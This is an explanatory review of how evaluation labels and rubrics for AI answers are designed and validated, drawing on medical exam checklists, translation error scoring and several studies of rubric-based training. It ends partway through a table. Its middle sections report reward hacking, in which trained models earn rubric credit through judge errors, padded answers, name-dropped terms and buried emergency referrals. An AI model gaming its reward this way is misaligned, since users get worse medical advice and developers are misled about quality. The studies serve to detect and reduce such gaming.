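Early studies also found that global ratings were better at separating novices from experts. In 1998 Regehr and colleagues found that global ratings by expert examiners had better evidence of validity than checklists, and that filling in a checklist as well didn't improve them. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, residents and experienced family physicians in psychiatric interviews. The experienced physicians got the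 highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores, probably because the checklist gave points for asking questions and they needed fewer questions to work out what was wrong.

Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Hodges and colleagues had used only two stations. In 2019 Wood and Pugh analyzed 27 stations taken by residents in their first to fourth years. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores didn't at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. The 2015 review also found that the two formats usually had similar evidence of validity. The problem found in 1999 therefore applies to some checklists but not to checklists in general.

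Agreement between raters varies widely from one checklist to another. *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training* studied 144 residents on an emergency care course and found that agreement between raters on whether actions were correct was only 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Checklist scores correlated at just 0.19 with examiners' global ratings. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, by contrast, reported agreement of 0.99 for a 22-item checklist on washing and putting on a gown and gloves, and the scores separated novices from more experienced staff.

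The choice of items also matters. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014), four clinicians reviewed checklists of about 20 items for six cases and picked out the items that would help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses. Keeping only those items raised the accuracy of the checklist records, measured by kappa, from 0.75 to 0.84. Internal consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.92, although shorter tests are usually less consistent. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform the other items without thinking, so points for those items don't reflect clinical reasoning. Reliability across cases improved only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. *Assessing professional competence*, by van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, argues that reliability depends on how widely a test samples performance, not on how structured it is. For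 AI evaluations, this would mean adding conversations before adding criteria.

### Counting errors in translations

Translation researchers use a different method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark each error in a translation, then label its type and severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave most major errors 5 points, most minor errors 1 point and minor punctuation errors 0.1. For each segment of text, usually a sentence, they averaged the point totals from three raters, with lower scores being better.

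They had professional translators use MQM on ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. Each group of ten included human translations. Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals gave the same translations a single score from 0 to 6. The table shows how some of the Chinese-to-English translations ranked:

| | Crowd, single score | Professionals, single score | Professionals, MQM |
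|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human translation B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| Online-B (machine) | 10th | 10th | 10th |

Across all ten, the crowd's ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the MQM ranking. For English to German, it was 0.90.

Professionals who gave a single score produced almost the same rankings as those who used MQM, so expertise, rather than splitting up the judgment, explains most of the difference from the crowd. Splitting the judgment does seem to have improved agreement. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between MQM raters in this study was 0.58 for German and 0.41 for English, significantly better than for single scores.

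If MQM clarified the question instead of replacing it, agreement should rise while the ranking stays the same. MQM also ranked every human translation above every machine translation, just as a good medical examination should rank experts above novices. But rankings average over many sentences, so they could hide differences in how the two methods score individual sentences.

MQM has some of the same weaknesses as rubrics. Five minor errors lower the score as much as one major error. Freitag and colleagues also left out the "critical" severity level that many versions include, because they expected raters to find it too subjective. Under their weights, a wrong dose in a translated medicine leaflet lowers the score no more than a major grammatical error does.

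Raters also miss errors, especially omissions. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared a new process that used highly skilled translators with a standard evaluation that used error span annotation, a simpler relative of MQM. The skilled translators found 90% of the errors marked in the standard evaluation, whose raters had found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between the errors people marked in different rounds was 0.45, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.20 for omissions.

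### Why the results differ

Checklists seem to work best when the task already consists of steps. Surgical scrubbing is such a task, because skipping a step is a mistake even for an experienced surgeon. In a patient interview, a physician who skips a question may already know the answer. Instructions to an AI are often more like scrubbing. If a user asks for three paragraphs in Spanish without jargon, the checklist mostly repeats the request. Good medical advice is more like the interview, because what an answer needs to say depends on the patient.

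MQM suits a less predictable task because raters look for anything wrong with a translation, including errors that nobody anticipated. They also decide for themselves how serious each error is. The structure affects how they record their judgments more than what they consider. Raters still need the expertise to recognize errors, although developers often hope a checklist will remove that need.

Adding up the parts also has to make sense. It does for translation errors, since two mistranslated sentences are usually about twice as bad as one. But in medical advice, good dosing instructions can't make up for failing to send someone with a possible brain bleed to hospital, so a total score could be misleading.

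For the headache question, a developer could combine the two approaches. Clinicians could mark every error in the answer and its severity, as MQM raters do. Because people often overlook omissions, the clinicians could also use a very short checklist of items that would change what happens to the patient, starting with the emergency referral. This would cost more than having a judge model tick ten boxes, but the developer could compare both methods on a small sample of answers before deciding whether the cheaper one is good enough.

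## What happens when a model is trained on the narrower label

A small sample can show how well the narrower label tracks quality in existing answers, but the match may not hold after training, because the model moves toward whatever raises its reward. WebGPT's developers warned, for example, that their procedure could reward cherry-picked references. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

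### Ten units of effort

Suppose the quality of a medical answer depends on the effort that goes into listing relevant facts, a, and the effort that goes into working out what this user needs, b. Both have diminishing returns:

quality = √a + √b

The reward depends only on a. In the answers that the developer checks before training, a and b happen to be equal, so ranking the answers by a gives the same order as ranking them by quality. The developer therefore concludes that the label is valid.

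The model starts with two units of each kind of effort and can learn to use ten in total:

| | a (the reward) | b | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Partway through | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| End of training | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best use of ten units | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

The reward rises throughout, while quality rises and then falls. The final answer is better than the first, but half the effort, split evenly, would have matched it. If the model had already been splitting ten units evenly, training would have lowered quality from 4.47 to 3.16. Whether a narrow reward does harm therefore depends on how good the model was at the start and when the developer stops training.

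Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment contracts. They modeled a worker who cares how much total effort a job takes but not how it is divided among tasks, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills being tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, an employer should reward an easily measured task less when competing tasks are harder to measure.

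*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this result to AI, using a self-driving car as an example. A developer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. A weaker reward for speed might therefore produce better driving. An AI has no fixed wage, but the usual penalty for moving too far from its original behavior has a similar effect, because it limits how hard the model pursues the reward.

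Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, proved a general version for AI training. If total effort is fixed and the reward omits at least one aspect of quality, the model puts too little effort into what is omitted, and quality falls short of the best possible. They call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

However, the shortfall can be small. In their setup, the trained model's behavior depends partly on the reward and partly on the developer's real goals, which the model has partly absorbed. If the two count equally in the example above, the model splits its effort 8–2 and quality is 4.24, only 5% below the best. If the reward counts for 90%, the split is about 9.9–0.1 and quality drops to 3.46. The theorem also compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training, so experiments are needed to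 show whether training on a narrow label makes answers worse.

### A weak judge model and an incomplete rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and one judge model checked answers against its criteria to produce the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

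This design separates two reasons a rubric score can rise without a real improvement. The first, which the paper calls verifier failure, is that the judge model credits the answer with meeting criteria it doesn't meet. The second is a limitation of the rubric's design, where the answer meets the criteria but is worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

To study verifier failure, the researchers ran the training twice in each subject, once with a weaker judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each subject.

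With the weaker judge model, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria the judge model had just started to credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early on and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge model, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

These percentages probably overstate how much the model was learning to exploit mistakes. A criterion whose verdict has just changed is more likely than most to be a borderline case or an error by the judge model. Errors will also make up a growing share of new credits once real improvement slows. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, are clearer evidence. With the weaker judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450, much like quality in the effort example.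 With the stronger judge, it ended at 31.6%.

The judge models made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, and when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. For example, a judge model might accept an answer that gives the daily limit for ibuprofen when the criterion also requires an explanation of the kidney risk. The stronger judge model made only about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

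Mahmoud and colleagues also found an easily computed signal for when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. The signal closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked at about the same time. But the comparison is only with the model's own attempts to satisfy the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

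### When the judge model is good and the answers still get worse

The medical run with the stronger judge model is the better test of the rubric itself. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, first with the rubrics and then without them. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

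They also scored the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become nearly three times as long.

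Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on things an answer should include. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its score on the "avoid" criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of safety disclaimers it supplied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, although its safety score fell slightly.

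The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer about ibuprofen but not every way the answer could mislead someone. The paper acknowledges that the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, since nobody trained a second model on more balanced rubrics.

The judgments made without rubrics also relied on criteria. The judge models had instructions to give separate scores for conciseness and relevance, and to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Some of the preference for the untrained model must come from these instructions. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so a longer answer could score lower even if the same share of its claims was wrong. This may have happened here, because answers that met more of the "include" criteria tended to make more claims and more wrong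 claims, while the share of wrong claims hardly changed. The extra errors still matter, because a patient could act on any of them.

Overall quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The paper links this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, but the questions themselves are a likelier explanation. The same model, trained on the original rubrics, answered both sets of questions, and the judge models scored quality without seeing any rubric. The trained model's answers to HealthBench questions were only 1.7 times as long as before training.

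### Higher coverage, less appropriate advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal with a different model and different judge models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics using the standard weighted sum, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways, both out of 100. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

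One test message was just "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in so much text that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics gave higher HealthBench scores than training with a plain rating. Those higher scores may not show that the advice got better, because the same kind of score rose in the result above while appropriateness fell by half.

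The researchers could see the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
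| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing an answer shows how much the reward changes when nothing important in the answer has changed. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice or adding a needless test changed the reward no more than paraphrasing did. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, so an answer that dropped the key advice and added a medical term would usually score higher than the original.

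### Criteria that must pass together

The last two columns of the table come from ProRubric, a remedy from the paper. Before training, a language model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. A group passes only if the answer meets every criterion in it (conjunctive grouping). The score is the combined weight of the passing groups divided by the total weight of all groups.

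This makes isolated points less valuable and rewards the model most for finishing groups that are nearly complete. If a group has three criteria worth one point each, and the model meets each of the first two 10% of the time, independently, then meeting the third completes the group only 1% of the time. Meeting it therefore earns an average of 0.03 points, where a plain sum would give 1. If the model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, meeting the third earns an average of 2.43 points.

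Each description also ends with a failure clause, which names a flaw that fails the whole group however good the rest of the answer is. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group about emergency care fails if the answer treats the situation as non-urgent.

Grouping alone doesn't fix the scoring in the earlier example of the sudden, severe headache. Answer A met nine of ten criteria but left out the emergency referral, while answer B included the referral but met only five others. Suppose a developer groups the referral with two other criteria and puts the remaining seven in a second group. A fails the first group and passes the second, so it scores 0.7. At best, B passes the first and fails the second, so it scores 0.3. A still wins, by a wider margin than the earlier 0.9 to 0.6. If the second group had a failure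 clause for answers that could delay urgent care, A's score would drop to zero.

Grouped criteria are also harder to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a common mistake was accepting an answer that meets only part of a criterion, and grouping gives every criterion several parts.

ProRubric nevertheless raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0, averaged over three training runs. Its reply about the baby's fever was half as long and met both criteria. But ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost in training, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. It still adds the groups' weights together, so extra material can earn points.

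### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

The two papers disagree about what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that fail to penalize important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts most of the blame on adding up the criteria, because changing only how they combine changes the result. Its experiments allow a comparison of the two explanations:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
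|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one new criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus one new criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

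Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Because the rubric still covered the same things, this is the best evidence that adding up the criteria is partly responsible for the lower appropriateness. Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria made almost no difference.

The result from using one overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, is harder to interpret. This method removes the sum, but it also lets the judge model mark down a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions rambling, so either change could explain the improvement. The effect of ProRubric's failure clauses is similarly ambiguous, because a clause about needless tests is in effect a new criterion. Removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

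The new criterion in the last two rows required the answer to address what the user had asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues, but some improvement was expected because the new criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures.

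With both changes, appropriateness was 17.1 points higher than with the weighted sum alone. Their separate gains add up to 19.0 points, which is close enough to suggest that the changes mostly fix different problems. These results don't support choosing one cause over the other. Even with both changes, the model was 11 points below where it started.

Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior, which is roughly equivalent to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, prevented most of the damage. With the strongest penalty tested, a model trained on the weighted sum kept an appropriateness of 49.3, but its coverage was only 28.4, so it had learned little from the rubric.

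A simpler method did better than any of these. The researchers also trained the model to imitate a published set of answers, each chosen from six attempts because it scored highest on a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and the HealthBench coverage score was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers leaves much less room to exploit a rubric than hundreds of training steps, in which a model can find ways to gain points without improving its answers. The imitated answers may also have been better than anything the small model could write on its own. Imitation lowered scores on a medical exam and a science test by 5 to 6 points.

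### Dropping criteria that a judge model can't apply consistently

Narrowing the reward has mostly looked harmful so far, but Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a case where it helped. In *RAR²*, they removed criteria during training if the judge model couldn't apply them consistently.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the judge model checked every answer against every criterion five times. This separates real differences between answers from noise in the verdicts. Averaging repeated checks reduces the noise, just as averaging several raters does. If a single check has a reliability of 0.29, the average of five has 0.67. Yin and colleagues dropped a criterion for a question unless there was at least a 55% chance that its reliability was 0.5 or higher. But they always kept criteria with a weight of 8 or more, and those with too little data to assess.

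They then scored the finished models on the complete rubrics, including criteria of the kind they had dropped. The table shows HealthBench scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Criteria used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.2 |
| Unreliable ones dropped | 49.7 |
| Stricter filter, about 26% dropped | 44.6 |
| Random ones dropped | 43.1 |

A larger model with 30 billion parameters also improved, from 69.7 to 74.3, and both models improved on tests of professional work such as law and finance. Human experts compared answers from the two versions of the smaller model without knowing which was which. They preferred the filtered version on 72 of 100 health questions and the unfiltered one on 9, with the rest tied. On legal and financial questions, they also preferred the filtered version, 79 to 18.

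This is good evidence that consistency helps in training. An unreliable criterion rewards some answers over others by chance, and the model learns from those chance differences. But dropping criteria can also do harm, since removing them at random made the model worse. Removing the noisiest ones helped more than it hurt, while the stricter filter removed too many useful ones. The break-even calculation predicts this kind of trade-off.

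The method also protected the most important criteria by exempting those with heavy weights from the filter. A developer who instead dropped every unreliable criterion might lose "makes the urgency clear" and keep "mentions the emergency department".

Another result from the same paper suggests that a more consistent judge model is not always a better one. Yin and colleagues could make the judge more stable by always taking its most likely output instead of sampling, but its agreement with human experts was then more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length with sampling.

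The experts in *RAR²* compared two models that had both trained on rubrics, so its result doesn't contradict the two papers on reward hacking. Both models could have become worse than the untrained model in the ways those papers describe, although the reward also penalized long answers, which may have limited the padding.

### Different judges, different subjects

The measured fall in appropriateness depends heavily on which model is judging. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured the 28-point fall, but a judge model from the same family as the one used in training measured a fall of only 8 points on the same criteria. On HealthBench's test of judge models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65), but it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

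Judge models can even disagree about whether training helped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two of them compare answers from the untrained model and the model trained on the weighted sum, without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
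| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The trained model's science answers were more complete but also more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length, but GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Human readers might well split the same way, since a student may want a thorough explanation while a researcher wants one fact.

Training on rubrics improved writing, according to both judge models. On a general measure of appropriateness that the researchers used for all four subjects, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers suggest that medicine did worst because a response can meet many of its criteria just by mentioning something, whereas a science criterion may require a derivation. They couldn't explain the improvement in writing. The style of rubric also differed between subjects, so the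 experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric style.

All the trained models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weaker judge model on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of false new credits grew by about the same amount. The researchers didn't repeat the test of the rubric's design at those sizes, and they trained only one model per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A more capable model might find it easier to meet the criteria, or easier to earn credit without meeting them.

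Of the three experiments, only *RAR²* had people compare the finished models' answers. None of them had people judge whether a model gave better advice after being trained on a rubric than before.

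## How to test whether a redesign changed what is measured

A developer can test a redesign by asking some raters the broad question and others the narrow one about the same AI answers. A full test has six steps:

1. Write down the broad question, along with a few answers that should pass or fail and the reasons why. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterward that the narrow question was what everyone meant all along.
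2. Assign raters at random to the broad or the narrow question, and have both groups label the same answers.
3. Ask experts the broad question about a subset of the answers. Give them plenty of time and don't show them the raters' labels.
4. Calculate how well the two groups' labels match each other and the experts' judgments.
5. Read the answers on which the two questions gave different results, and work out why.
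6. Train a model on the narrow labels, then repeat steps 2 to 5 on its answers.

The last step is expensive but hard to replace. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics, its answers got worse, but this showed only when judges compared them without the rubric.

### Two groups, one set of answers

If the two groups contain different kinds of people, the developer can't tell whether the people or the question changed the labels. Random assignment solves this problem. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, provide a good model. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task, all with the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech. Each version collected three labels for each of the same 3,000 tweets. (Reiter and colleagues later reanalyzed these ratings.)

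The share of labels marking a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across versions of the labeling task. When Kern and colleagues took the most common label for each tweet, any two versions agreed about hate speech at an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Task design doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because two groups doing the same version would have disagreed too. With three labels per tweet in each version, the researchers couldn't compare two majorities from the same version. A developer should therefore collect enough labels to split each version's group in two and compare the halves.

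Kern and colleagues also trained a small language model on each version's labels. The models' hate speech predictions agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.84, so much of the mismatch between the labels was probably noise that training averaged out. But these models only predicted labels, and reward hacking can arise when a model writes answers, so raters in step 6 have to judge new answers.

### Correcting for unreliability

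Even if two questions measured exactly the same thing, random errors would keep their labels from matching perfectly. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. If the broad and narrow constructs correlate at rho, and their labels have reliabilities r_b and r_n, the labels should correlate at rho × √r_b × √r_n. Rearranging gives

rho = observed correlation / √(r_b × r_n)

Suppose the two groups' labels correlate at 0.45, and the reliabilities are 0.36 for the broad question and 0.81 for the narrow one. Dividing 0.45 by the square root of 0.36 × 0.81, which is 0.54, corrects for noise in the labels and gives 0.83. The questions are therefore much more closely related than the raw correlation suggests, and most of the mismatch comes from noise in the broad labels. The questions still differ, because squaring 0.83 gives 0.69, which leaves about 31% of the variation in the broad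 construct unrelated to the narrow one.

The break-even rule for choosing between the narrow and broad labels is equivalent to checking whether their observed correlation is higher than the broad question's reliability. Here 0.45 is higher than 0.36, so the narrow labels predict the broad labels better than a second set of broad labels would.

The correction can be very imprecise. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) derives a confidence interval that allows for error in the reliabilities as well as in the correlation. If each label in the example is an average from three raters, the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 1 with 100 answers and 0.71 to 0.96 with 1,000. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores, so it is only a rough guide for yes/no labels.

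Correcting a correlation for unreliability is less dependable when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated noisy psychology experiments in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), human ratings averaged by occupation had a reliability of 0.093. Even a perfect measure of the same construct would correlate with such ratings at only about 0.30, so the correction would more than triple any observed correlation. Because the reliability estimate is itself uncertain, the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.

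The formula also assumes that errors in the two sets of labels are unrelated. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, show that related errors can push a correlation up or down. If one rater answers both questions and misreads the dose, both labels will be wrong and the questions will look more alike than they are. Having a separate group of raters answer each question prevents this.

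Separate groups can still share a bias. Suppose truth and polished writing each account for half the consistent variation in the broad labels, and support and polish each account for half in the narrow labels. Even if truth, support and polish were all unrelated, the shared response to polish would produce a corrected correlation of 0.5.

Ratings can be highly reliable even when a redesign has changed what they measure. Narayanan found almost no correlation between expert and crowd ratings of the same summaries, but notes that both sets would look sound after a correction for noise. She also compared them with scores from six judge models. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for one 64 times larger, but the correlation with the crowd never rose above about 0.05. A developer who had only the crowd's ratings would have concluded that every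 judge model was useless.

The expert judgments in step 3 are the main protection against shared bias, but they help only if the experts don't have the same bias. Some of the answers they judge should be a random sample, so that the results apply to the whole set. The rest can be answers for which the two questions produced different judgments, since these show the most about what the redesign changed.

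### Reading the disagreements

Examining individual disagreements can show why two labels differ, which a correlation can't. For *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two people judged whether a fact-checking note written for one social media post also applied to another. They disagreed on 48 of 186 pairs, and half of those disagreements involved just two notes. The researchers then looked for the reasons. In 14 cases the raters differed over whether the new post made a factual claim at all, and in 13 one of them had missed something in the text. A clearer definition of "factual claim" might resolve those 14 cases but wouldn't help with the 13 oversights.

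A developer comparing a broad and a narrow question can do the same. If most answers that pass the leaflet question and fail the truth question involve a user's other medicines, the narrow question left out something important. If most of them are misreadings, the redesign may be fine.

Another test is whether surface features predict the labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to guess which of two responses was preferred in a public dataset, using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. Across four datasets, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They did best on a dataset of human votes, perhaps because people really do prefer longer answers. If such a program predicts the narrow labels much better than the broad ones, raters may have started to rely on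 appearance.

### Edits with a known effect

Developers can also test validity by editing answers. They need to know only whether an edit should change the answer's label, not whether the original answer was correct. For example, changing the daily limit in the ibuprofen answer from 1,200 mg to 12,000 mg should lower its score for truth, while reordering its sentences should leave the score unchanged.

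Chen and colleagues built a test like this for judge models that assess whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They calculated two figures for each judge model:

- Invariance (S) is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity (R) is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

A judge model needs both invariance (keeping its verdict when an edit shouldn't matter) and sensitivity (changing its verdict when an edit should matter). Measuring only one is not enough, because a model that always gives the same verdict is perfectly invariant, and a model that changes its verdict after every edit is perfectly sensitive. Most earlier tests of judge models measured only invariance.

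The meaningful edits either widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made the claim stronger, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The harmless edits changed formatting, word order or formality.

A language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family screened them. Three people then judged which edits mattered, so that the test would not just compare models with each other. They labeled all 478 pairs of sentences independently, without knowing which sentence had been edited. For each pair, they decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words responsible. Any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

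Chen and colleagues decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement was below 75%. This removed two supposedly harmless types, padding a sentence and elaborating on it. In an early batch, the model had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. After the researchers blocked such phrases, one of the three people still thought that describing something more precisely changed what a sentence claimed. The final set had 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

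The seven judge models graded each sentence on a scale, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each model that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to meaningful edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 9.3%. All seven changed their verdict more often when an edit widened the scope than when it strengthened the wording (38.3% against 26.2% on average). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

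Most of the judge models were small or cheap, so the best current ones may do better. A model could also detect a change without moving its grade past the cutoff. The abstract reports that asking a model for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but Chen and colleagues hadn't yet run that experiment.

The same method can test a redesign if the developer applies each edit under both questions. For the ibuprofen answer, the labels should respond like this:

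| Edit | Is this good advice for this user? | Does the cited leaflet support this? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the answer's sentences | No change | No change |
| Raise the daily limit to 12,000 mg | Falls | Falls |
| Add to the user's message that they take an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic | Falls | No change |
| Cite a leaflet with a wrong limit, and change the answer to match | Falls | No change |

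The last two rows show the cases that the narrow question leaves out. The developer can then decide whether those cases are common or dangerous enough to matter.

Testing with edited answers can only check for problems that somebody has thought of. It also works best when a small change clearly makes an answer better or worse, which is easier to arrange by changing a dose than by changing the tone.

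### Keeping some of the broad question

If the test shows that the narrow question misses something important, the developer doesn't have to go back to asking only the broad one.

The easiest remedy is to add an open question after the narrow one: "Is anything important wrong that the criteria miss?" Raters will disagree about this more than about the criteria, so a majority vote is a poor way to combine their answers. Suppose each of three raters has a 40% chance of noticing a serious omission. A majority will notice it only 35% of the time, but at least one rater will notice it 78% of the time. If each rater also raises a false alarm on 5% of good answers, about 14% of good answers will be flagged at least once. An expert can check the flagged answers, which is easier if raters have to quote the problem, as Chen and colleagues required.

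The evidence for asking an open question is indirect. In the ProRubric experiments, adding one broad criterion to a medical rubric recovered some of the appropriateness lost during training, but a judge model rather than people applied the criterion.

Developers can also let raters answer "cannot tell". Without that option, two raters who both think the ibuprofen answer depends on the user's tablets may guess differently and appear to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lets raters select every label they consider reasonable. When a task is underspecified, this records more information than making them choose one. A rater who selects both "correct" and "incorrect" has shown that the answer depends on something the user didn't say, whereas "cannot tell" could also mean that the rater doesn't know enough pharmacology. With either option, developers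 should report the share of such responses, because leaving them out would be another way of removing disputed items.

More context helps if raters need it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated ambiguity, which makes individual raters unsure, from disagreement between raters who may each be confident. They tested two remedies on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic a comment is:

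| Remedy | What it reduced, in the worst 10% of cases | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
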